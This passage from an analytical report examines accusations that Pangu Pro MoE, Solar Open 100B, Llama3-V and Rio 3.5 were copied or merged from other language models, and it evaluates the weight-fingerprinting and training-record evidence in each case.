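Other parts of the paper are weaker. Pangu uses a different tokenizer from Qwen, and the group could only guess that Huawei had given the unmatched tokens new random embeddings. The paper also argues that the fingerprint must be robust because it survived the 13 trillion tokens of training that Huawei reports. That argument is circular because it assumes Huawei started from Qwen. The paper also accuses Huawei of fabricating its technical report and suggests that the main contributors probably knew, though a correlation between weights can't show what they knew.

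### Huawei's denial

Huawei's AI research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied on 5 July. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had important innovations in its architecture and technical features. It also said the model was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips.

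The lab acknowledged using other people's code. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the developers had referred to open-source code under the relevant standards. Huawei says it licensed and marked all such components properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Huawei also pointed to its own way of arranging the experts in groups, according to Efficient Ops' article on the two models.

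The claim about incremental training directly contradicts HonestAGI. The other points do little to settle the dispute. An upcycled model also has a new architecture, and a developer can group the experts in a new way after copying the weights. A correct licence notice on the code doesn't show where the weights came from. Training on Ascend chips fits either account, because a developer can continue training a copied model on any suitable hardware. The Decoder's report on the statement mentions no training logs or intermediate versions of the model.

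HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found a copy on the Wayback Machine, a web archive. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to repeat the calculations. This is probably too pessimistic. Although removing the analysis made the group harder to question, others could still check its main result because Huawei had published the weights and the formula takes only a few lines of code.

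### How a high correlation can mislead

A correlation removes each curve's average but leaves its trend. Suppose the spread of weights rises through four layers as 1, 2, 3, 4 in one model and as 10, 11, 13, 14 in another. The correlation is 0.99, although the curves share only a rising trend. Real curves are longer and more detailed, but neighbouring layers often have similar values, so a model with dozens of layers provides far fewer independent data points than it has layers.

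HonestAGI's comparison with other pairs is therefore the strongest part of the group's case. But it covers only 66 pairs, all drawn from the same twelve models. Scores within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and many of those pairs match models of different sizes from one series. If such a pair can reach 0.9 without shared weights, 0.927 is less exceptional than it looks beside a range of 0.3 to 0.7.

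Chen, Shang and Liu tested HonestAGI's measure on more pairs of models in 2026. Pairs with a shared base scored high, as they should. But the scores for models by different developers overlapped substantially with those for different sizes of one series, around 0.92. No pair in either group shares weights, so some high scores apparently come from similar training. The researchers rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1, so their 0.92 may not equal a correlation of 0.92.

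Similar training is a less plausible explanation when the models come from two companies with different data and hardware, though Huawei could still have followed Alibaba's published methods closely. HonestAGI's result is a good reason to investigate further, but it can't reliably distinguish a copied model from a close imitation.

### A test based on the embeddings

A more direct test looks for individual weights that correspond. Ruichong Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, starts with the embedding tables E and E′ of two models, using only the tokens that both vocabularies contain. The method calculates E′ᵀE and finds the rotation Ũ that best lines up the two tables. It then looks for the reordering P of the internal positions that comes closest to this rotation. The strength of the match is the trace

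c = tr(PŨᵀ).

If the models have n internal positions, c can be at most n. For unrelated models, Ũ should behave like a random rotation, which makes a large c extremely unlikely. The method allows for having searched all n! possible orders and bounds the p-value by

log p ≤ log(n!) − c²/2.

For n = 896, log(n!) is about 5,199, so a trace becomes significant at roughly 102. A trace of 94.5 is not significant, while a trace of 325.9 gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

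These two traces come from an experiment that is relevant to HonestAGI's guess about the tokenizer. Zhang took Qwen2.5-0.5B, deleted its embeddings and trained it with the vocabulary of an unrelated model. After 1.64 billion tokens, the test found no significant match with the original. After 3.28 billion it matched 828 of the 896 positions correctly, and after 4.82 billion it matched all of them. The test should therefore still work if a developer replaces a model's tokenizer and then trains the model on trillions of tokens.

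Zhang also checked whether shared training data could produce a match, using four small models that covered every combination of two random starting points and two datasets. Models with the same starting point matched, but models with different starting points did not, even when trained on the same text. HonestAGI's paper has no such control.

In a later version of the paper, Zhang applied the test to 25 models, including Pangu Pro MoE. The paper lists Moonlight and Kimi-K2 as independently developed and several other models as confirmed derivatives, but it places Pangu among "models of unclear origin". That classification neither clears Huawei nor confirms the accusation. Zhang adds that the method isn't designed to make direct accusations, and it can't show which of two related models came first.

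### South Korea's "from scratch" requirement

The case against Upstage had more immediate consequences because the company was competing in a government programme. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT wanted domestic models that could perform at least 95% as well as leading models elsewhere. KoreaTechDesk, a news site, lists five teams in the programme: Upstage, Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and NC AI. The first evaluation, due in January 2026, would eliminate one of them.

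The programme required teams to train their models from scratch. The ministry said it would judge this by technical evidence, such as random starting weights and a complete training record. Any reuse of trained weights would disqualify a model. Upstage had trained its model, Solar Open 100B, on processors the government allocated, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

In an analysis published on GitHub on 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, called Solar Open a derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The main evidence was the cosine similarity of the two models' normalization weights, which is 96.8% according to KoreaTechDesk and 0.99 according to Sionic AI's later account. Other accusations concerned the tokenizer, the code and its licence.

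An open model's licence normally permits fine-tuning. The programme's rules were stricter, so the accusation was serious even if Upstage had complied with every licence.

### Upstage's public answer

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, denied the accusation the next day at a briefing in Seoul, where he showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and called for an apology. Digital Today, a Korean news outlet, reports that about 70 people from industry and government attended and about 2,000 watched online.

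On the main point, Kim said that normalization weights are naturally similar in independent language models and that cosine similarity is the wrong way to compare them. Sionic AI's later analysis supports both statements. Kim also argued that because the normalization weights make up only about 0.0004% of Solar Open, the other 99.9996% was completely different from GLM. That doesn't follow, because Sionic AI hadn't compared the other weights, and the percentage measures only how much of the model the accusation covered.

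Kim also compared the vocabularies. The other model's has about 150,000 entries and Solar Open's has about 196,000. They share only 80,000, or 41% of Solar Open's. According to Kim, tokenizers from the same family usually overlap by more than 70%. This is reasonable evidence that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but weak evidence about the rest of the model, because a developer can attach a new vocabulary to copied weights, as Zhang did with Qwen2.5-0.5B.

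Another argument was that Upstage couldn't have reused Zhipu's training code because developers don't publish such code. That argument applies to a claim about copied training code, but fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air requires only its weights, which are on Hugging Face.

Upstage did reuse some code for running the finished model. Kim said the code came from an open-source Hugging Face codebase, that Upstage used it to make Solar Open easier to run, and that the Apache 2.0 licence allows this. Upstage then changed the licence notice to cite the source accurately. The licence does allow reuse, but anyone who redistributes the code must keep its attribution notices. The correction suggests the original notice was mistaken, though Kim denied that Upstage had manipulated the licence. The mistake is not evidence of copied weights, since the same code can run a model trained from scratch.

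### What the architecture adds

Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (5 January 2026) discloses that the company studied its competitors' designs. Upstage chose an expert setup close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Solar Open has 128 experts, eight of which process each token, and one more that processes every token.

Other parts of the two models differ. GLM-4.5 begins with layers that have no experts, while Solar Open uses experts throughout. Solar Open has 48 layers, and Sionic AI lists 46 for GLM-4.5-Air. A plain fine-tune keeps the shape of its base, so Solar Open can't be a plain fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage could in theory have copied part of that model and rebuilt the rest. Both models use hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers, which would make some weight matrices easier to copy.

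Upstage reports that it planned to train on 20 trillion tokens in three months with 480 of NVIDIA's B200 processors. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per token for each active weight. Solar Open has 12 billion active weights, so it would need about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Each processor has a peak speed of roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the processors would have to run at about 17% of their maximum to finish in three months. The schedule is therefore realistic, as Upstage's account requires, but this doesn't prove that the account is true.

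### Why unrelated normalization weights look alike

A normalization layer multiplies each of a model's internal numbers by a learned weight. These weights usually start at 1 and stay positive. Take two sets of four:

a = (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0)

b = (1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9)

The products add up to 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.1 + 0.9 = 4.0. The squares in each list add up to 4.02, so the cosine is 4.0 / 4.02 = 0.995, which looks like an almost perfect match.

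Each list has an average of 1. Subtracting it leaves

a − 1 = (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0)

b − 1 = (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1).

Wherever one list has a nonzero number, the other has a zero, so all four products are zero and the correlation is zero too. The two models change different positions, and the cosine of 0.995 comes entirely from their shared average.

This happens with any lists whose values are close to a positive average. Let v be the standard deviation of a list divided by its average, and r the correlation between the lists. Then

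cosine = (1 + r × vₐ × v_b) / √((1 + vₐ²)(1 + v_b²)).

In the example, r is zero and v is 0.071 for both lists, so the cosine is 0.995. If v were 0.23 and r were still zero, the cosine would be 0.95. The less the weights vary, the closer the cosine gets to 1, whatever their pattern.

Subtracting the average, or mean-centring, solves this problem. Ordinary weight matrices rarely have it because their positive and negative values nearly cancel out, so their average is already close to zero.

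### Sionic AI's second analysis

In *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, Sionic AI repeated the comparison with the averages removed and added other models as controls. These include INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which is unrelated to either disputed model.

| Pair | Relationship | Raw cosine | After removing the averages |
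|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Known derivative | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

With 4,096 weights per layer, chance produces correlations of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Solar Open therefore resembles GLM no more than Phi does. The 0.95 appears to be an average over layers, and the 0.99 appears to be the value for the best layer, so the table doesn't prove that Phi is closer. But the best layer for Solar Open and GLM also reached 0.99, so the original evidence would have implicated Phi too.

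The company also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM, in case someone had moved the layers. The average cosine was 0.950 for layers with the same number and 0.940 for all other pairs. After centring, the averages were 0.013 and 0.011. A fine-tune would show a clear match between corresponding layers.

INTELLECT-3 would be a poor control if its developers had frozen the normalization weights, because those weights would then match automatically. Sionic AI checked and found that fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of the normalization weights in the first three layers but only about 0.1% in the deepest ones, so the developers had trained these weights, but lightly. The control therefore shows what an ordinary fine-tune looks like, but not how much similarity would remain after trillions of tokens of further training.

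Some details of the analysis are inconsistent. In an appendix, the cosines for matching layers average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.0012, but a single layer at 0.99, as in the main text, would raise the standard deviation to nearly 0.006. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because the centred values are close to zero in both the main text and the appendix.

Sionic AI concluded that normalization weights alone aren't enough to determine whether one model comes from another. It calculated that they make up less than 0.0002% of Solar Open, half of Kim's figure, apparently because it counted only one of the two normalization layers in each block.

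The new result removes the evidence for the accusation and makes an ordinary fine-tune very unlikely. It does not prove that Upstage trained every weight from scratch, because reordering a copied model's internal positions would also bring this correlation close to zero. Reordering wouldn't change the average of the weights, which is 0.3 to 0.4 in Solar Open and about 1 in GLM, but someone determined to hide the copying could change that too by scaling one layer and compensating in the next.

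Sionic AI recommends testing the models with HuRef and REEF. HuRef is a sensible choice because its combined matrices don't depend on the order of the internal positions. REEF is a poor choice because when Zhang applied it to two unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, some pairs of layers had similarities above 0.9. Zhang's test would also suit this dispute, because the models share 80,000 tokens, far more than the 4,096 it needs for models of this width.

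### Training records as evidence

Weight comparisons can show that a particular source is unlikely, but they can't rule out every possible source. Training records can provide positive evidence that a developer started from random weights.

The simplest record is the loss curve. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so with Solar Open's vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, its loss would be about log(196,608), or 12.2. A fine-tune that keeps its base model's vocabulary starts much lower, because it can already predict text.

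Kim showed loss curves that began high and fell gradually, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, that rose steadily. Both are consistent with training from scratch, but a high starting loss does not prove it. In Zhang's experiment with a replaced vocabulary, the new embeddings were all zero, so the model must have started with a loss of about log(50,304), or 10.8, even though the rest of it came from Qwen. Such a model would probably improve much faster than a new one, so how quickly the loss falls is better evidence than how high it starts.

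Checkpoints are stronger evidence because an examiner can compare their weights. If the first checkpoint is random, its attention matrices should have no relation to GLM's. The weights should then change gradually from one checkpoint to the next, ending at the published model. An examiner with the data and settings could also repeat the training between two checkpoints and see whether the result is close to the second. A developer can fake a log in a text editor, but faking a series of checkpoints that passes this test would be very difficult.

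People at a briefing can see a chart but can't verify it without the files. KoreaTechDesk reported on 3 January that the ministry would do further checks before its mid-January evaluation. Those checks could be much more informative than the public event.

The answer could also matter for later models. In its January report, Upstage anticipated enlarging Solar Open to about 200 billion weights by depth up-scaling, a technique that repeats layers of an existing model and was used to build SOLAR-10.7B. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), published in July, describes a successor with 250 billion weights. If Upstage built the successor by enlarging Solar Open, its lineage includes Solar Open's.

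### Comparing the two cases

| | Pangu Pro MoE | Solar Open 100B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for copying | Correlation of 0.927 between spread curves | Cosine of 0.968 or 0.99 between normalization weights |
| Unrelated pairs | Mostly 0.3 to 0.7, but up to 0.9 within the Qwen family | About 0.99 for Phi, in the second analysis |
| Known derivatives | Fine-tunes and an upcycled model, all with similar curves | INTELLECT-3, in the second analysis |
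| Developer's response | Written denial | Denial, with logs and checkpoints |

HonestAGI's accusation included both kinds of control, known derivatives and unrelated models, and Pangu scored more like a derivative than like most unrelated models. For Solar Open, the second analysis included a known derivative and an unrelated model, and the unrelated model was enough to show that the original score wasn't evidence of copying. A study needs both controls. If Sionic AI had tested only INTELLECT-3, a real derivative, a raw cosine near 1 would have seemed to confirm the accusation.

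The controls also have to resemble the disputed case. HonestAGI's upcycled Qwen model was a good choice because it had been changed in the same way that Huawei allegedly changed its model. The group's unrelated pairs were less suitable. The most useful unrelated pairs would be models from different companies with similar designs and training methods, since a court or a licensing team would have to rule out those similarities as an innocent explanation.

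Upstage's defence was stronger than Huawei's because it included training records, which the programme's rules gave the company a reason to keep. Huawei's reported reply included no such records, but that isn't evidence of copying, since companies have commercial reasons to keep them private. Huawei could still give an independent examiner an early checkpoint of Pangu Pro MoE and a series of later ones. If the attention weights in the early checkpoint were random, and the later checkpoints showed them developing into those of the released model, the correlation of 0.927 would no longer be a reason to suspect copying.

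## Llama3-V and Rio 3.5, two copies that were admitted

In two other disputes, the developers conceded the main point within days. In June 2024, two of the three developers of Llama3-V, a model that reads text and images, apologised to the Chinese team whose model it closely matched. In June 2026, Rio de Janeiro's municipal IT company, IplanRio, confirmed that it had made Rio 3.5 by merging two Chinese models. IplanRio had credited only one of them, and the developer of the other had worked out from the weights how they had been merged.

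### Llama3-V's code and settings

Siddharth Sharma, Aksh Garg and Mustafa Aljadery released Llama3-V on 29 May 2024. They claimed they could train a model better than OpenAI's GPT-4V for only $500, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). Users soon noticed that Llama3-V resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the start-up ModelBest and Tsinghua University had released the same month. Both models use Meta's Llama 3 to process language, so some resemblance was normal.

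In the discussion *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, Hugging Face user pzc163 compared the published files. The MiniCPM team then ran the Llama3-V model itself and posted the results there.

| What matched | How they checked |
|---|---|
| Code for slicing images, loading data and condensing image features | pzc163 compared the files side by side and found new formatting and variable names |
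| Model structure and configuration file | Same comparison, which again found only different variable names |
| Tokenizer, including special tokens that the MiniCPM team had invented | pzc163 compared it with the tokenizers of two MiniCPM models |
| Layout of the weight file | The MiniCPM team renamed the tensors and ran the file with its own code and settings |
| Reading of ancient Chinese characters | The MiniCPM team tested several models on 1,000 images |
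| Operation of websites | The MiniCPM team found identical errors in a format it had defined internally |

Llama3-V's code is very close to a renamed copy (a Type 2 clone) of MiniCPM's. Llama3-V had cited another project, LLaVA-UHD, for its design, but pzc163 found that its code matched MiniCPM's in details where MiniCPM differs from LLaVA-UHD.

One author suggested that the tokenizer came from an older model, MiniCPM-V 2. That can't be right, because the shared tokenizer consists of Llama 3's vocabulary plus a few MiniCPM tokens, and MiniCPM-V 2 came out before Llama 3. pzc163 also found that MiniCPM-V 2's tokenizer file differs from the shared one in content and size.

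None of this shows that the weights came from MiniCPM. Even the successful run with MiniCPM's code shows only that the tensors have the right shapes, and a model trained from scratch with the same design would also run.

### Mistakes in reading bamboo strips

The characters are much better evidence. They come from bamboo strips of China's Warring States period (475–221 BC), which the MiniCPM team had recently scanned and labelled by hand. The team had trained its model on the images but had not published them, so another developer could not have trained on the same data.

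The team tested several models based on Llama 3 on 1,000 images and counted how often each pair gave exactly the same answer. Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 agreed on 87% of the images, while every other pair agreed on none.

Of the 1,000 images, Llama3-V misread 236 and MiniCPM misread 194, including 182 that both misread. Both models were therefore right on 752. Since they gave the same answer on about 870, they must have given the same wrong answer on roughly 118. Unrelated models are very unlikely to make the same mistake so often when there are thousands of characters to choose from, even if they find the same images difficult.

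Distillation could pass on such mistakes, but Llama3-V's developers would have needed pictures of these rare characters and a reason to collect MiniCPM's answers about them. Copied weights are a much simpler explanation, especially for two models released in the same month.

The MiniCPM team also suspected that someone had added random noise to the weights. Following a GitHub user's instructions, the team added noise to a copy of its own model, and the copy scored almost exactly like Llama3-V on the characters. Noise would explain why Llama3-V made more errors than MiniCPM. It would change the file's hash but hardly affect the cosine similarity between the original and noisy weights. If the noise is a tenth as large as the weights, the cosine similarity is 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995.

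The team raised the noise only as a question, but it also uploaded a copy of Llama3-V's weights, so anyone could subtract MiniCPM's weights and check whether the remainder looked random.

### The authors' response

According to pzc163, the Llama3-V team first deleted a complaint from their GitHub page and hid the model on Hugging Face. Sharma and Garg then apologised on X and withdrew the model. TechNode quotes them as saying that "Mustafa, who wrote the code" had described extensions, which they promoted without knowing about the earlier work. Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024) also quotes an apology for not doing full due diligence.

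The two authors thus admitted that the work wasn't original, but they didn't explain how they made the copy. The $500 claim also became meaningless, because the cost of altering a finished model doesn't measure the cost of training one.

Many newspapers called Llama3-V a Stanford project because Sharma and Garg studied there. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) notes that the project had no link to the university's AI department.

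### Rio's claim and Nex-AGI's accusation

IplanRio had announced an earlier family of open models in April 2026. Its president said then that the company had taken Alibaba's Qwen and modified it, according to *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) on the programming blog AkitaOnRails.

Rio 3.5 Open 397B followed in June. It has 397 billion weights, of which 17 billion are active for each token. IplanRio later replaced its model card, but a third-party copy, Manusagents' *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, preserves the original text. In it, IplanRio named itself as the developer, described the model as "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B" and released it under the MIT licence. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. IplanRio also thanked the Qwen team and the inventors of SwiReasoning, a way of running a model so that it reasons partly in internal numbers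 instead of words.

The card didn't mention Nex-N2-Pro, a model from Nex-AGI, a laboratory at the Shanghai Innovation Institute. Nex-AGI had made it by post-training the same Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, according to its own model card, *Nex-N2-Pro*.

Nex-AGI published its accusation on GitHub on 14 June. The post, by a user called 00INDEX, described Rio as a direct merge of about 60% Nex-N2-Pro and 40% Qwen3.5, with no sign of training by IplanRio. Its analysis found the same blend in every tensor of all 60 layers.

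### Calculating the mixing share

Suppose that Rio is a weighted average of the two models, and let α be Nex's share. Then for every weight,

rio = α × nex + (1 − α) × qwen.

Subtracting Qwen's weight from both sides gives

rio − qwen = α × (nex − qwen), so α = (rio − qwen) / (nex − qwen).

If a weight is 0.200 in Qwen, 0.210 in Nex and 0.206 in Rio, then α is 0.006/0.010, or 0.6. A single weight proves nothing, since any fine-tune of Qwen could happen to have 0.206 there. A merge has to give the same share everywhere, as in this invented example with four weights:

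| Qwen | Nex | Merge | Share | Separate fine-tune | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.206 | 0.6 | 0.206 | 0.6 |
| −0.150 | −0.170 | −0.162 | 0.6 | −0.142 | −0.4 |
| 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.6 | 0.076 | −0.8 |
| 0.310 | 0.300 | 0.304 | 0.6 | 0.303 | 0.7 |

Real weights don't fit so neatly, because model files round them. Near 0.2, neighbouring values in the BF16 format are about 0.001 apart, so rounding alone could move the first share from 0.6 to 0.55 or 0.65. An examiner therefore looks for the one share that fits a whole tensor best. With n for Nex's differences from Qwen and r for Rio's, the least-squares answer is

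α = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …) / (n₁² + n₂² + …).

This gives 0.6 for the merge in the table and −0.08 for the separate fine-tune. The cosine between n and r measures how well a single share fits, and it is 1 for the merge and −0.16 for the fine-tune.

AkitaOnRails reproduces Nex-AGI's measurements for four parts of the network:

| Part of Rio | Nex's share | Fit (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen separately for each token | 0.571 | 0.993 |
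| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | about 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear attention, a cheaper variant | about 0.586 | 0.984 |

These cosines are very high for differences between models. In a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the cosine between two unrelated sets of changes would typically be within 1/4,096 of zero, so 0.99 is about 4,000 standard deviations from zero.

The shares also rule out two simpler histories. Nex's share would be close to zero if IplanRio had trained Qwen on its own data, and close to 1 if it had trained Nex-N2-Pro a little further.

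Nex-AGI overstated the match when it called the recipe "exact" on X. The measured shares run from 0.571 to 0.586, and a perfect merge would have a cosine even closer to 1. Rounding probably explains part of the gap. IplanRio may also have used slightly different shares for different parts of the model, or changed the model a little after merging. Any such change was small compared with what came from Nex.

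### Why the shared base has to be subtracted

An examiner who compared the complete weights instead of their differences from Qwen would learn very little. In the invented example, the cosine between the complete weights and Nex's is 0.9997 for the merge and 0.998 for the separate fine-tune. Both are high because all the models are derived from Qwen and differ from it only slightly. To tell whether one fine-tune contains another, the examiner has to compare those small differences.

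Subtracting the base also makes clear what this particular merge contained. Nex-N2-Pro is already Qwen plus the changes from Nex-AGI's training, so mixing Qwen back in adds nothing new. Rio's weights are roughly

qwen + 0.58 × (nex − qwen),

which is Qwen with a weakened version of Nex-AGI's changes.

The published test scores fit this description. Rio scored between Qwen and Nex-N2-Pro on seven of the eight tests that appear on both developers' cards. On the eighth, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA Diamond, Rio scored 0.2 points higher than Nex.

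| Test | Qwen3.5 | Rio 3.5 | Nex-N2-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 52.5 | 70.8 | 75.3 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 6.0 | 23.0 | 33.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 50.9 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| Apex (mathematics) | 9.4 | 29.2 | 36.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 88.4 | 90.9 | 90.7 |

The developers may have run the tests differently, and scores don't have to change in proportion to weights, so this is only supporting evidence. SwiReasoning also raised Rio's scores. In a Hugging Face discussion attached to prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, the Rio team gave scores without SwiReasoning of 54.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and 22.9 on Apex, both almost exactly halfway between Qwen's and Nex's. The team labelled this part of the improvement "Training", but if the file was a plain merge, Nex-AGI had done the training.

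### Recovering the recipe of any merge

Bin Adil and Aamir built a general version of this calculation into modelDNA. For a suspected merge y, a base x₀ and candidate parents x₁ to x_k, the tool looks for the shares that make

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + … + α_k(x_k − x₀)

as accurate as possible, in the sense of the smallest total squared error. The base gets whatever share is left, so all the shares add up to one. Nex-AGI's formula is the case with one candidate.

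The calculation fails unless the shares are forced to add up to one. The parents of a merge are usually so alike that many combinations of large positive and negative shares fit almost equally well, and small rounding differences determine which fits best. The constraint is equivalent to subtracting the base, which leaves only the changes made by each fine-tune. These changes point in nearly unrelated directions unless the fine-tunes share training data or a parent.

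The tool applies this to its sampled weights, so it doesn't need the complete files. Sampling doesn't bias the result, because if a model is a 60:40 mixture, any sample from matching positions is too.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on two merges with published recipes. One of them, NeuralPipe-7B, combines two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B in shares that vary from layer to layer. Its developer used slerp, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, but for models this similar the result is almost the same as a weighted average. The correlation between the recovered and published shares was 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for the feed-forward layers. Correlation doesn't detect a constant error, but the largest error for attention was only 0.048. The only visible mismatch in the feed-forward layers was in the first one, where the two parents are so nearly identical that no method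 could recover their shares.

The second merge, Monarch-7B, has three parents. Its developer used a technique that randomly drops some of each parent's changes before combining them.

| Parent of Monarch-7B | Published share | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.291 |

Every share is within 0.011 of the published one, yet modelDNA labelled the case "ambiguous". It calls something a merge only if mixing explains the weights much better than any single parent does. Its measure is

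gain = 1 − (error of the best mixture) / (error of the best single parent).

An exact merge has a gain near 1, and a merge fine-tuned afterwards has about 0.4. A fine-tune that isn't a merge can still reach about 0.25, because adding a second candidate always improves the fit a little. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold at 0.30 to avoid calling such models merges. Monarch-7B is a real merge, but it reached only 0.219 because the dropped changes act like noise and two of its parents are very similar. The tool therefore missed it, even though it had recovered the merge's shares correctly.

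The tool's result also depends on which candidate models it is given. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool Monarch-7B and two decoys, it assigned Monarch-7B a share of 1.000. When they gave it only more distant ancestors, it assigned one of them 0.44, although AlphaMonarch's developer had never mixed that model in directly. Readers can treat such shares as a record of how a model was made only if they are confident that the candidates include its real parents.

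The tool wasn't tested on Rio, but Nex-AGI's measurements imply a gain of roughly 0.75 to 0.84, far above the threshold, if error means straight-line distance between weights. Two published recipes are a small test of the method in general, but Rio is an easy case because the two models are compatible and their shared base is known.

### "I am Nex, from Nex-AGI"

Nex-AGI's other evidence was the name the model used for itself. Rio came with a system prompt, a hidden instruction placed before the user's message, that identified the model as Rio. Nex-AGI removed the prompt and asked 120 questions about the model's identity. "Nex" appeared in 95 answers (79%), "Nex-AGI" in 88 (73%) and "Rio" in none. Some answers also repeated Nex-AGI's description of itself as an alliance built by the Shanghai Innovation Institute.

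A model learns its name from training text, which can come from another model. If IplanRio had trained Qwen on Nex-N2-Pro's answers, the result might also call itself Nex without containing any of Nex's weights. The institutional details point to Nex-AGI more specifically than the name does, since few other texts would contain them, but Rio could have learned them from Nex's answers too. Rio's answers therefore suggest that it learned something from Nex, but only the weights show that it was a merge.

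None of the 120 answers mentioned "Rio", so the true rate is probably below 2.5%. Any training IplanRio had done evidently hadn't taught the model its new name, though some developers rely on a system prompt for that. The test would have been stronger if Nex-AGI had also asked Nex-N2-Pro and an acknowledged fine-tune of Qwen the same questions, to see how often each gives its developer's name.

A correct name is even weaker evidence of independence, because anyone who copies a model can easily change its stated identity with a system prompt or a short fine-tune, with little effect on its weights.

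### Did IplanRio upload the wrong file?

IplanRio changed the model card about an hour after the accusation, according to AkitaOnRails. In the new card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, the company states that it merged Nex-N2-Pro with Qwen3.5 and then applied on-policy distillation, in which the merged model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them. IplanRio apologised and said it had uploaded the merged version by mistake instead of the final, distilled one. It also removed the weight files.

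IplanRio repeated the explanation in a statement to the Brazilian technology site TecMundo. The company said it had chosen merging because it was efficient and needed little computing power, and it blamed human error for the missing credit (Gonçalves, 2026, *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*).

A mistaken upload is plausible. A team could sensibly merge first and distill afterwards, and could easily confuse two large sets of files with the same structure. But a mistaken upload doesn't explain why the model card left out Nex-N2-Pro. IplanRio says the final model also came from the merge, so the card would have been incomplete even with the right files.

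A test from before the accusation also raises doubts. A user ran the public merged file on Apex without SwiReasoning and got 29 of 120 answers right, or 24.2%, against the 22.9% IplanRio had reported. If IplanRio had measured its scores on a better, distilled model, the merged file should have done worse. With so few answers, the result is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the distilled model could still have been somewhat better. The Rio team thanked the user and didn't suggest anything was wrong with the file.

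The distilled model would be the best evidence. Its weights should still contain a large share of Nex's changes, plus a substantial further change that no mixture of Nex and Qwen can explain. The revised card includes a promise to upload the correct model "as soon as possible" but gives no date and doesn't name the stronger teacher.

Nobody outside the dispute appears to have published a repeat of Nex-AGI's calculation. AkitaOnRails didn't attempt one, and neither did tarruda, who published a quantized copy of the withdrawn model in *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*. A repeat is less important because IplanRio confirmed the merge, which it had good reason to deny if it could. However, the company confirmed only which two models were merged, not the share of each.

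The surviving copies would still allow a check. Quantization adds rounding errors, which may be larger than the differences between the models and would lower the cosine. But these errors are mostly unrelated to Nex's changes, so they would mostly cancel out when the share is calculated.

### What was allowed and what was wrong

Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen3.5 are both under the Apache 2.0 licence, so IplanRio didn't need permission to merge them and publish the result. Nex-AGI's complaint was about credit. The licence did require IplanRio to include a copy of the licence and, as with the code Upstage reused, to keep the existing attribution notices. AkitaOnRails argues that IplanRio could release its own additions under the MIT licence but couldn't replace the Apache terms on everything else.

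The description was wrong whether or not the licence was breached. Readers of the original card would have concluded that IplanRio had trained Qwen itself and that the higher scores came from this work. The card also said that the company had trained the model specifically to reason in internal numbers, which can't be true of a plain merge. In a post that AkitaOnRails quotes, the Rio politician Eduardo Cavaliere described a model "trained in Rio with public funding over the last year". Another person involved replied that the project had used computing credits instead of public money.

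Nex-AGI had faced a similar but milder complaint. In a discussion attached to *Nex-N2-mini*, a smaller model in the same series, a user called its model card deceptive because it mentioned Qwen only far down the page and Hugging Face's family tree didn't list the model as a fine-tune. Nex-AGI replied that it had never meant to hide this. The cases differ because Nex-AGI had named its base in the text. Still, a program that reads only the base-model field would have missed Nex-N2-mini's link to Qwen. For Rio, it would have found Qwen but missed Nex.

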